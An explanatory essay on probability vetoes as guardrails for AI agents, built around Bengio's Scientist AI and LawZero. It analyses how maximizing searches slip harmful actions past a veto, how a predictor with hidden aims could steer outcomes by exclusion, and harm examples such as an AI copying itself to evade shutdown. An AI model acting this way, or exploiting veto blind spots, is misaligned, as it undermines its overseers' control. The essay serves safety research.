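# Using a probabilistic predictor to veto harmful actions rather than to select the best one

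## What a probability veto is and where the proposal comes from

A probability veto is a safety check on an AI system's actions. Before the system carries out an action, a second system estimates how likely it is to cause a specified harm, and the action does not run if the estimate is too high. The veto is a type of guardrail, the engineering term for a check that inspects an AI system's output before it can affect anything outside. Much of the interest in guardrails is due to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own by writing and running code, sending messages, and moving files. The fullest proposal for a probability veto is Scientist AI, a design by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, in which the checking system makes predictions and has no goals of its own.

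A probability veto uses a predictor only to reject dangerous actions that something else has proposed. One could instead use the predictor to select an action, by forecasting the outcome of each available option and taking the one with the best forecast.

### The four parts

The *proposer* suggests an action. It is usually an AI agent, but the term covers anything whose output needs checking. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose the same check for a self-driving car's decisions, scientific experiments that a program suggests, and their own system's answers.

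The *predictor* takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the predictor returns 0.05. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, computes the probabilities of words instead. The probability that a text continues with "the files are safe" depends on what people tend to write, so it can differ from the probability that the files are safe.

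For a veto, the statement is about a *harm event* H, a yes-or-no outcome that people have defined in advance and want to prevent. The predictor estimates P(H | action, context), the probability of H given this action in this context. The context is the information available to the predictor about the situation, such as the task, the state of the machine and what the agent has done so far.

The *rule* then compares the estimated probability of harm with a threshold C and lets the action run if the estimate is at or below C. Otherwise it rejects the action, and the system uses a *fallback*, which may be to do nothing, carry out a safe default action, let the proposer try again, or hand the decision to a person.

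### An example: freeing disk space

Suppose a server's disk is nearly full and an agent must free space. H is the permanent loss of data that someone needs. The agent could delete old-looking files, compress them, move them to other storage, or wait. Waiting also carries a little risk, because a full disk can make a program fail while it is saving. The figures below are illustrative.

| Action | Chance of success | Estimated probability of harm | Log-odds of harm | Veto at C = 2% |
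|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 95% | 20% | −1.39 | rejects |
| Compress | 90% | 1.69% | −4.06 | allows |
| Move | 70% | 0.4% | −5.52 | allows |
| Wait | 0% | 0.1% | −6.91 | allows |

*Argmax* is the mathematical name for the option with the highest score. When the score is the chance of success, the argmax is "delete". Deleting is five percentage points more likely to succeed than compressing, but its estimated risk is nearly twelve times as high, and choosing by the chance of success alone doesn't take that risk into account.

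A veto at C = 2% rejects "delete" and permits the other three actions without ranking them. Waiting, which frees no space, is permitted just as compressing is. Some other part of the system therefore has to choose among the permitted actions, and how it chooses affects the safety of the whole system. A veto normally checks one proposed action at a time rather than a table like this one. If the proposal is "delete", the veto rejects it, and what happens next depends on the fallback.

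The veto can make two kinds of mistake. A *false pass* is a harmful action that it allows, and a *false rejection* is a harmless action that it blocks. Both happen even when the predictor is as good as the available information permits. A predictor is *calibrated* if, among all the statements to which it gives 20%, about 20% turn out to be true. If the estimates are calibrated, about 17 in a thousand compressions like this one would lose somebody's data, and the veto would allow all 17. About 800 in a thousand deletions would do no damage, and the veto would block all 800. Lowering C reduces false passes but increases false rejections. Reducing both requires more information or better use of it.

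The table includes a log-odds column because part of the Scientist AI work states its rule in that form. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or one to four. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −1.39. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by equal factors, which makes small risks easier to compare. Choosing "move" instead of "wait" adds only 0.3 percentage points of risk but multiplies the odds of losing data by four. "Compress" multiplies them by about 17 and "delete" by about 250.

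Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use this scale to measure how much danger an action adds. Their rule takes the log-odds of harm if the system acts, subtracts the log-odds of harm if it abstains, and blocks the action when the difference exceeds a limit θ (α in the paper). If waiting counts as abstaining, the difference is 2.84 for "compress" and 5.52 for "delete".

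The Scientist AI design starts from theories to arrive at a figure such as 20%. A *theory* here is one complete hypothesis about how the world produces the data, including how likely harm is. Each theory begins with a probability, called the prior. When data arrive, one multiplies each prior by the probability of those data under that theory, then rescales the results so they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the probability of each theory given the data.

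A folder called "old" might be rubbish, or somebody might still work from it. Suppose each theory has a prior of one half. The access log then shows that someone opened the folder yesterday, which had a 10% chance under the first theory and a 40% chance under the second. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding chance gives 0.05 and 0.20, and dividing each product by their sum gives a posterior of 20% for rubbish and 80% for a folder in use. An ordinary forecast of harm averages the theories' predictions using these weights. A cautious veto may require something stricter than the average, which is covered by separate mathematical work on harm bounds.

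### From oracles to Scientist AI

AI safety researchers have long discussed machines that only answer questions, which they call oracles. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed how to control and use one in their 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box*. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025, an oracle can still affect the world because people act on its answers, and if it had aims of its own, it could pursue them through the answers it chose.

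In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguish their design from that tradition. They say earlier work tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. They propose instead to train the system inside the box, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences.

In 2024 Bengio, Michael Cohen and others released the preprint *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which is the source of the harm bounds. The Scientist AI paper followed in February 2025. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025). His founding statement, *Introducing LawZero*, reduces the guardrail to one question, "is this proposed action from the AI agent likely to cause harm?", and an instruction to reject the action if it is. The formal safety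 argument, published in the summer of 2026, concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions.

### What the 2025 paper claims for the guardrail

The 2025 version of Scientist AI has two components. A world model generates theories that explain the observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to put probabilities on answers to questions. When the two are used as a guardrail, the world model first generates the plausible interpretations of a safety rule. For example, a rule about "data that someone needs" might or might not cover files that a program could rebuild in an hour. The inference machine then estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one interpretation, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above the threshold.

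The words "at least one" make this stricter than checking each interpretation separately. If an action has a 1.5% chance of violating one interpretation and a 1.2% chance of violating another, its chance of violating at least one is between 1.5% and 2.7%. It may therefore fail a 2% threshold that it would pass under either interpretation alone.

Bengio and colleagues also propose that the guardrail refuse questions whose premise is impossible. The conditional probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits the training objective. The answer is then useless as a safety check, and if the predictor had hidden aims, they could influence it. Very improbable premises cause similar problems because the calculation becomes numerically unstable, so the guardrail can also reject those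 questions or pass them to a human.

They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because otherwise the agent might get around the check. Even then, they write that more research is needed to learn whether the process would guarantee safety when a powerful agent hides its goals. They call the guardrail a valuable line of defence, but suspect that stronger guarantees would also require constraints on how people build the agent. The same system could also be used before deployment to assess an agent during its training, suggest safer modifications and generate artificial stress tests.

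The plan has a quick version and a slow one. The quick version is to fine-tune an existing language model, or train it further, to produce short explanations that can be used to estimate risk. Bengio and colleagues concede that such a model is not perfectly reliable, and they see it as a stopgap that gives weaker assurance. The slow version is to train a new system from scratch to approximate the posterior. They would start over because existing models learn by imitating people and then by pursuing rewards, and either could leave the checking system with goals.

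Blocking agents' harmful actions is one of three proposed uses. The second is scientific research. The system would represent several competing theories, and a second program would propose experiments expected to reduce the uncertainty about which is right. Because nobody can list every possible experiment, that program would sample experiments at random, favouring the more informative ones, and the guardrail would reject any that were dangerous or unethical. The third use is to help human scientists find out whether a safe superintelligent agent can be built and, if so, how. In the longer term, Bengio also hopes to build safe agents on the same foundation.

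Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can easily be turned into an agent. A user could write a small program that queries the predictor for what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, feeds the result back and queries it again. This loop is an agent, even though the predictor itself has no goals. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to check these exchanges too, but they do not think technical measures will be enough without laws and treaties.

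### What exists so far

The 2026 paper adds that ordinary code, which people can audit, queries the predictor and decides what leaves the system. The "action" under review is often the release of an answer. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether doing X, Y and Z would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance. The system then estimates a 30% probability that showing the user this number would lead to harm, so it returns the symbol "noprediction" instead. The system should also estimate the expected harm from withholding the answer, because the rule uses the difference between the expected harm from releasing it and from withholding it. The example gives no figure for that baseline, but with a 30% chance of harm from a deadly toxin, it would hardly change the decision.

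Much of this design has yet to be built or tested. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the stage that sorts raw text into established facts and mere records of who claimed what, but state that they provide no completed algorithm for it. The release that accompanied the paper, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes experiments that would test the assumptions but reports no results. It also notes that the argument covers only the danger that a predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. Honest mistakes matter a good deal for a veto. A predictor with no hidden goals will let the deletion through if it puts the probability of harm at 1% because it has never encountered a backup failure.

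Money and computing power have arrived faster than results. On 27 July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. On 16 September LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, in a text where Scientist AI "is being developed" and "is expected to" provide guardrails. (BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* has the full sum as secured, which is more than "up to" promises.)

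LawZero had about 40 staff in July. Its managers said then that their immediate goal was a tool they could attach to existing models, and that they had not decided what the eventual product would be (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Bengio has since said that LawZero has shifted its research toward shorter-term goals because he now expects things to go wrong sooner than he used to (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

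None of these announcements and articles describes a working prototype or a test of the complete system. The rule and the threshold take only a few lines of code, and a language model can already supply rough estimates of harm, but the system still lacks a predictor whose estimates there is good reason to trust. The evidence on probability vetoes so far consists of theorems, small simulations and tests of simpler guardrails on present-day agents. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026. It intends to use Scientist AI first to monitor agents built on models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini and block actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

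## Whether a veto avoids the pressure of maximizing a forecast

Whether a veto avoids the problems of argmax depends mostly on how the system picks among the actions that pass.

The trouble with argmax is that every forecast contains errors, and the option with the best forecast out of many is often one whose error happened to flatter it. The more options there are, the larger that error tends to be. A veto weakens this pressure because it uses the harm estimate only as a limit. The combined system solves the problem

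maximize value(a), subject to P(H | a, context) ≤ C

where a is an action and its value is whatever the system is trying to achieve, such as the chance of freeing disk space. An action gains nothing by getting further below the limit. With C at 2%, an estimate of 1.9% is as good as one of 0.1%, so the predictor's errors matter only when they move an action across the line.

A system with a veto still maximizes, but only over the permitted actions. When value and risk rise together, the best permitted action tends to be close to the risk limit, where a small error can change whether it is vetoed. In the disk-space example, compressing had both the best chance of success and the highest risk of the permitted actions.

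### Drawing proposals until one passes

Suppose first that no part of the system maximizes anything. The proposer draws actions at random from a fixed distribution q, the veto checks each one, and the system runs the first action that passes. Because q is fixed, a rejection doesn't affect later proposals, as it would if the proposer were an agent that learned from its rejections.

Let s be the share of draws that pass. An action that passes then runs with probability q(a)/s, because the passing actions divide the whole probability among themselves in their original proportions. If h(a) is the true probability that action a leads to harm, the system's probability of causing harm is the sum of q(a)h(a)/s over the passing actions. Including the rejected actions in the sum can only increase it, since no h(a) is negative. But the sum of q(a)h(a) over all actions is just the proposer's average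 harm with no veto at all. Therefore

harm with the veto ≤ (average harm of the proposer) / (share that passes)

If the proposer's draws have an average 0.1% risk of harm and the veto passes half of them, the average risk among those that pass is at most 0.2%. This limit holds however inaccurate the veto is. Even the worst veto, which would pass every harmful action and reject only harmless ones, would only double the risk. A veto that passed half the draws at random would leave the risk at 0.1%, and one that passed half the draws but only 2% of the harmful ones would reduce it to 0.004%.

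This limit on risk gets weaker as the veto gets stricter. It rises to 10% if only 1% of draws pass, and to 100% if only 0.1% pass, at which point it no longer limits anything. A strict veto is safer when its estimates are good, but when they are bad, each rejection leads to another draw that may be harmful and still pass. Capping the number of draws helps, because with at most m draws the risk also cannot exceed m times the proposer's average. If the first rejection ends the task, and stopping does no harm, even the worst veto cannot raise the risk above the proposer's average of 0.1%.

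To use the limit, someone has to know the proposer's average harm. If reviewers check 3,000 independent proposals and find no harmful ones, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average is below about 0.1%. That may be good enough when the harm is lost files, but it is far too weak for a catastrophe.

The limit also applies only to one action at a time. Over ten steps that each pass half the draws, a harm that depends on the whole combination can become up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely. For example, an agent could write a harmful program one character at a time, with no single character being dangerous. If each step can only cause harm of its own, the factor stays at two. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect. They suggest giving each release a fixed allowance of risk, or keeping a running budget,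 but leave the details to whoever deploys the system.

### Quantilizers

The same arithmetic appears in an older proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it. It sorts the actions by expected utility, the average value of their results, and picks at random from the top fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's article, states that the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

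Picking from the top tenth makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was before, so expected harm can grow at most tenfold. This holds even for harms that nobody thought to put in the utility function. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility.

The share of proposed actions that pass a veto corresponds to the quantilizer's fraction. A quantilizer sorts actions by utility, which adds some risk in return for more useful actions. A veto instead sorts them by estimated harm, which makes the system safer if the estimates are any good but doesn't make its actions more useful. A builder can combine the two by sampling from the most valuable tenth of the permitted actions. If half the proposed actions pass the veto, the combined factor is 2 × 10 = 20, so if the proposer's average harm is 0.1%, the combined system's is at most 2%.

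*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates the idea with a heap of apples. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected it. Optimizing as hard as possible might instead leave only bad apples to choose from.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and it is unclear where a trustworthy one would come from. For a veto placed in front of an AI agent, the base distribution is the agent's own behaviour, which is what is in doubt. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

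*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, considers making systems optimize less strongly, on the theory that finding a harmful shortcut takes more optimization than finding the intended behaviour. It concludes that this would restrict planning and execution in general, significantly reducing performance, and would probably not be worth it.

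A veto could avoid much of that drawback because it removes the actions that look dangerous and leaves the system free to optimize over the rest, but this freedom also weakens the guarantee.

### Taking the most valuable permitted action

Most people who build an agent want the best acceptable action rather than a random one. If the system collects n passing draws and runs the most valuable, no action can be more than n times as likely to run as it was under a single passing draw, so the limit on the risk of harm grows by a factor of n. The table starts from the earlier limit of 0.2%. Its last column gives the actual risk in the worst case, where 0.2% of the passing draws are certain to cause harm and are also the most valuable.

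| Passing draws compared | Limit on harm | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 20% | 18% |
| 500 | 100% | 63% |
| 1,000 | none | 86% |

From 500 draws on, the limit says nothing. A program that searches through plans can easily compare more than that.

These figures assume a useless veto, but the same problem arises with a good one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate actions are harmful, and each harmful action has an independent 2% chance of passing by mistake. Of the 990 harmless actions, 800 pass. On average, 0.2 harmful actions also pass, so an action picked at random from those that pass has about a 0.025% chance of being harmful (0.2 out of 800).

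If the harmful actions are also the most valuable, argmax picks one whenever at least one passes the veto. The veto stops all ten harmful actions with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so argmax picks a harmful action about 18% of the time. That is more than 700 times the risk of a random pick from the same candidates after the same veto.

The table below compares four rules between these extremes, with and without the veto. In the second row, each harmful action is worth five times as much as a harmless one.

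| How the system picks | Harmful without the veto | Harmful with the veto |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 0.025% |
| At random, in proportion to value | 4.8% | 0.12% |
| At random from the most valuable tenth | 10% | 0.25% |
| The most valuable | 100% | 18% |

The veto cuts the risk by a factor of about 40 under the three random rules and by a factor of five or six under argmax. The smaller reduction is still worth having, but someone who tested the veto on randomly chosen proposals would badly overestimate how much it protects a system that maximizes.

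A larger search widens the difference. With 10,000 candidates in the same proportions, 100 are harmful, and argmax picks a harmful one about 87% of the time, while the risk from a random pick is still 0.025%. To keep argmax's risk at 18%, the veto's false-pass rate would have to fall roughly in proportion to the increase in candidates, in this case from 2% to about 0.2%.

One of the example's two important assumptions is that the false passes are independent. If all ten harmful actions were versions of one trick, the veto would catch either all of them or none, and argmax would pick a harmful action only 2% of the time. But a trick that got past the veto once would probably get past it again on the next task.

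The other assumption is that the harmful actions are the most valuable. If value were unrelated to harm, argmax would be no more dangerous than a random pick. The two are often related because harm can be a by-product of a shortcut, as when an agent frees disk space by deleting files that somebody needs. The connection is likely to be strongest for hard goals. If none of the 800 harmless actions achieves the goal, any action that appears to achieve it and still passes the veto deserves suspicion. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their own design, if asked for plans, might find unsafe loopholes when its goal is difficult to satisfy alongside the safety specification.

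Bengio and colleagues favour sampling over maximizing for generating answers and experiments. One of their tools is the *generative flow network*, which learns to produce objects with probability proportional to a score, as in the second row of the table. How well this protects against the pressure of maximizing depends on how steeply the probability rises with the score, which engineers can adjust through a setting called the temperature. Bengio and colleagues note that changing the temperature can turn these networks into approximate optimizers, and warn that sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization. A builder who wants better results can therefore move from the second row towards the last one without changing the veto.

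### Taking the action that looks safest

Picking the permitted action with the lowest estimated harm, instead of the one with the highest value, is still an argmax, with the harm estimate as the score. It directly favors actions whose harm the predictor underestimates.

In a mild case, the only damage from choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk is a misleading estimate. Suppose 1,000 actions all have a true harm probability of 0.67%, and the predictor's log-odds are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates is typically about 3.2 standard deviations too low, which gives a probability of 0.026%. The chosen action is as risky as any other, but its estimated risk is about 25 times lower than its true risk.

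The problem is more serious when the predictor sometimes severely underestimates a large risk. Suppose 990 actions have a true risk of 0.5%, which the predictor estimates correctly, and 10 have a true risk of 50%. For each of those 10, the predictor has a 2% chance of missing the danger and returning 0.01%. With C at 1%, a random permitted action leads to harm about 0.51% of the time. The action with the lowest estimate leads to harm about 9.6% of the time, nearly 19 times as often, because any dangerous action the predictor misses will have the lowest estimate.

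*Embedded Agency* places both cases under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. The mild case is the *regressional* form, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise. The blind spot resembles the *extremal* form, in which the score loses its connection to the goal at unusual values. The forms tend to appear one after another as optimization increases, so a rule that works well on 20 candidates may fail on 20,000.

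If a predictor computed the exact posterior from a sound prior, 0.01% would be the best available estimate of the risk even after a search through thousands of actions. A trained predictor only approximates the posterior. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that with enough training, confident mistakes become rare on the queries the system typically receives, but they note that any particular predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual ones. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk from a large set tends to select actions on which the predictor is overconfident.

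The same paper permits a limited choice of this kind. Publishing a prediction can change the event it is about. For example, if a trusted forecaster says a bank has a 5% chance of collapse, depositors may stay calm and the 5% may be right. If the forecaster says 90%, they may rush to withdraw their money and make the 90% right. Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each is still the predictor's answer after accounting for the effect of publishing it, so accuracy alone cannot determine which to release.

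Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the *scaffold*, their name for the ordinary code around the predictor. The scaffold must follow explicit, audited criteria, and it may prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. Doing so still minimizes over the predictor's estimates. With two or three candidates, this adds little pressure, because the risk from any choice among them is at most the sum of their individual risks. Applying the same criterion to thousands of candidate actions would bring back the blind-spot problem, even if the criterion were explicit and audited.

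### Whether a predictor with a veto is an agent

Much of the case for Scientist AI depends on the predictor not being an agent. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that an AI system can pose the dangers they describe only if it is intelligent, has affordances (ways to act on the world), and is goal-directed, which they define as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. They claim that removing any one of these properties would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their design removes goals and restricts affordances by allowing the predictor to output only probabilities.

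They illustrate the definition with a chess program, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained to give observed outcomes a high probability is not goal-directed, because its training objective favours no outcome over another. But they say the classifier would have a preference if its builders artificially gave one class twice the weight of the other.

By that standard, the veto rule itself encodes a preference. A threshold of 2% blocks an action that is 97% likely to be harmless, which makes sense only if a false pass is worse than a false rejection. Bengio and colleagues accept this in the 2026 paper, where they call the guardrailed predictor "intentionally consequence-sensitive". They put the preference in the scaffold, where people can read it, and keep it out of the predictor's training. They also note that a scaffold may combine the guardrail with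 an untrusted agent, in which case the whole system may be agentic even though the predictor is not. Their safety argument does not cover such agents.

Critics object that the line between a predictor and an agent is much less sharp than the chess example suggests. Suppose someone trains a classifier only to rate chess moves by quality. A program that plays the top-rated move turns this classifier into a chess player without changing the model. On this view, being able to describe a system as a mere predictor is little evidence that it is safe.

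The reply is that what matters is how the outputs come about. A dangerous agent chooses its outputs for their effects. If people changed how they responded to those outputs, the agent would have to change them too in order to get the same result. An honest predictor gives the same probability for a move whether somebody plays it, ignores it or does the opposite. (Self-fulfilling forecasts are an exception, since there the response is part of what the predictor must forecast.)

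I think both sides are right, but about different things. The reply gives a good reason to expect that an honest predictor won't scheme against the people who use it. But it doesn't show that a system is safe if it uses the predictor's answers to search for the best action. Even if the predictor has no hidden goal, ordinary errors and a rule that maximizes are enough for that search to find harmful actions, as the 18% in the earlier example shows.

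A veto doesn't by itself avoid the pressure of maximizing a forecast, because a strict enough threshold leaves only the action that maximizing would select. Suppose a chess model estimates the probability of losing after each of 30 legal moves. If a veto blocks moves above 40% and the system picks randomly from the rest, it plays aimlessly but avoids the worst blunders. As the threshold comes down, fewer moves pass and the play improves. When only one move passes, it is the one with the lowest estimated probability of losing, which argmax would also have chosen.

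### Deciding an outcome by exclusion

A veto can therefore decide what happens without proposing anything, by rejecting every alternative but one. In the disk-space example, the veto permits compressing, moving and waiting. If the estimates for compressing and moving were both 2.1%, only waiting would pass and the disk would stay nearly full, though each rejection would look like ordinary caution.

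Retries strengthen this effect. Suppose the proposer suggests some action once in a thousand draws. If the veto rejects everything else and the system keeps drawing until something passes, that action is certain to run, after a thousand draws on average. The limit for a fixed proposer therefore gives little protection at low pass rates. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the veto can make an action up to 1,000 times as likely. If the system stops after ten draws, the chance that the action runs is about 1%.

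Exclusion can happen by accident if a predictor overestimates the risk of anything unfamiliar and so pushes every decision towards the familiar option. It could also be deliberate if the predictor had an aim of its own. Consequence invariance, the requirement that training never favours a predictor because of what its answers cause, is meant to keep such an aim from developing.

The harm event doesn't capture this kind of influence. Suppose an agent must choose between two equally safe suppliers, and H is a data breach. If the predictor overestimates the risk of a breach at one supplier, the other gets every contract. No breach occurs and the veto never makes a false pass. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that raises the risk of H too far, so it doesn't cover who gets the contracts. People could define H more broadly, but only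 if they anticipated the problem.

Even for H itself, blocking everything is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues assume for their analysis that withholding an answer is the conservative option. They say that settings where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a conservative default action.

Exclusion shows up in the veto's records. A builder can log the share of proposals that pass and the number of options left when the system acts. If the share drops sharply, or one option keeps passing while the alternatives are rejected, a person can check whether the rejected actions were really dangerous.

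## Defining the harm and what happens after a rejection

Whether a rejected action was dangerous depends on how the builders of the veto define harm. Before the predictor can estimate anything, they have to decide which event counts as H, by what date it must happen, and what baseline to compare the risk of acting with. They also have to decide what the system does after a rejection. The baseline and the fallback are closely linked, since doing nothing is the usual baseline and also the simplest fallback.

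### Choosing the event and the period

Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave the definition of harm, H, to the designers. They call choosing it a difficult normative question and say that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would by itself arguably solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend). They think an imperfect H is good enough for their purposes, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it. That is less reassuring when the proposer searches hard for the most valuable permitted action, because it will tend to find harms that H leaves out, just as it finds harms that the predictor misses.

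The paper's examples of H are large-scale harms. In one, the system reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by copying itself to an outside server. In another, a single actor gains economic, computational or political resources beyond a set limit. Harms like these would require many wrong answers from the predictor, or very large errors, and the paper's safety theorem covers only harms of that kind. One ordinary mistake can be enough to lose a folder, so the theorem is of little use for the disk-space agent, although the veto rule works the same way in both cases.

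Because H is a yes-or-no event, losing one spreadsheet counts the same as losing the whole archive. A builder can distinguish these cases by defining several events with separate limits, such as losing any needed file and losing more than a thousand.

H also needs an end date. Someone might not miss a folder deleted in January until their tax return is due in April, so a one-week window would count the deletion as harmless. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of ways to limit how much an agent changes the world, also notes that the window must be long enough to include delayed effects.

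### A fixed label or a written rule

The simplest H is a fixed label that a program can check, such as "a file on the backup list is missing on 30 April". Its meaning is clear, and the records show afterwards whether H occurred, unless somebody has tampered with them. But it doesn't cover files that were never on the list.

A written rule against "permanent loss of data that someone needs" covers those files too, but people can read it in more than one way. Suppose the agent proposes to delete a folder that a program could rebuild in an hour. On a narrow reading, only irreplaceable data count, and the probability of harm is 0.1%. On a broad reading, rebuildable files count if anyone needs them in the meantime, and the probability is 60%. If the predictor's posterior is 95% for the narrow reading and 5% for the broad one, then

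P(H) = 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 3.1%

and a veto at C = 2% rejects the deletion. A label fixed on the narrow reading, by far the likelier one, would have let it through.

Averaging can also make a veto less cautious. If the probability of harm is 2.2% under a strict reading with a weight of 80%, and zero under a lenient reading, the average is 1.76% and the action passes, although a label fixed on the strict reading would have blocked it. The 2025 version of Scientist AI avoids this by using the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading.

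Under plain averaging, a reading with a posterior below 2% cannot trigger a 2% veto by itself. A reading the predictor hasn't learned to consider has no effect under either method.

### Harm compared with what

On the most common account, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The actions a veto blocks therefore depend on what counts as "otherwise".

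*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The death rate is 20% with both treatments, so if H is the patient's death, a veto must block both or neither.

Richens and colleagues define harm relative to a default action, in this case no treatment. H then becomes the death of a patient who would have lived without treatment. Its probability is zero for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2, because half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered anyway. A 2% veto now blocks only treatment 2, consistent with doctors' preference for treatment 1. But this probability is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Outcome statistics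 alone cannot establish the 10%, so the predictor also needs a causal model of how the treatment works.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the default action can never be harmful under this definition. If a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the original illness, they argue that the doctor has harmed the patient even if following the guidelines was the default. They instead compare the outcome with a default level of well-being. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative could have led to a better one.

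*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, gives harm figures of 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. Treatment 1 is no longer harmless because the paper also compares it with treatment 2, which would have cured four-fifths of the patients who die under treatment 1. A veto with a 2% threshold based on these figures would block both treatments and leave the patient with a 50% chance of dying.

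The default level also separates harm from a failure to help. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. For the disk-space agent, skipping a backup might be harmless on a test server, but if the company has promised its customers nightly backups, doing nothing can cause harm.

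### The excess log-odds rule

The 2026 Scientist AI paper makes the comparison with doing nothing part of the veto rule. The system rejects a release, meaning an answer or action that it is about to let out, when

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | abstain) ≥ θ

where logit means log-odds. Both probabilities are forecasts of what the system's choice would cause. Ordinary correlations could mislead here: people often restore backups after losing data, so restoring goes together with data loss without causing it.

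Subtracting the baseline removes risks that the action doesn't affect. If a failing disk has a 30% chance of losing data this week whatever the agent does, an absolute limit of 2% blocks every action, even sending a warning to the administrator. The warning adds no risk, so the excess rule allows it.

In the disk-space example, moving files instead of waiting raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.4%, an excess of 1.39. On the failing disk, another action might raise the probability from 30% to 35%. The odds of harm rise from 0.43 to 0.54, a factor of 1.26, so the excess is only 0.23. But over a thousand decisions of each kind, the first action would add three losses and the second would add fifty.

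The table compares a 2% limit on the probability of harm, a limit of one percentage point on the added risk, and a limit of θ = 1 on the excess log-odds. The numbers are illustrative. The last row describes either of the two treatments, with H as the patient's death.

| Probability of H, abstaining → acting | Limit on probability | Limit on added risk | Limit on excess log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
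| 0.1% → 0.4% | allows | allows | rejects (1.39) |
| 30% → 35% | rejects | rejects | allows (0.23) |
| 50% → 20% | rejects | allows | allows (−1.39) |

Log-odds are the better measure for rare catastrophes. If an event almost never happens by itself, an action that multiplies its odds has probably created a new way for it to happen. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is less than 0.1 percentage points, but 6.9 in log-odds. Percentage points are better when the harm is common and someone has to weigh it against a benefit, because expected losses grow in proportion to the probability, not the odds. A builder who is worried about both kinds of harm can set a limit on each measure and reject any action that exceeds either one.

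The excess also depends heavily on the period. Suppose the 0.1% risk of waiting recurs every day, while moving the files adds its 0.3 percentage points once. Over one day, the excess for moving is 1.39. Over a year, the risk is 30.6% for waiting and 30.8% for moving, so the excess falls to 0.01. A period long enough to include delayed effects can therefore hide the risk that the action adds. Limiting H to the files that the agent touches would avoid most of this problem.

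A baseline of zero causes the opposite problem, because any nonzero risk then exceeds it by an infinite amount in log-odds. Bengio and colleagues keep probabilities between a small number ε and 1 − ε for this reason. But against a zero baseline, a risk of one in ten thousand has an excess of 4.6 if ε is one in a million and 11.5 if ε is one in a billion, so the choice of ε can determine whether an action passes.

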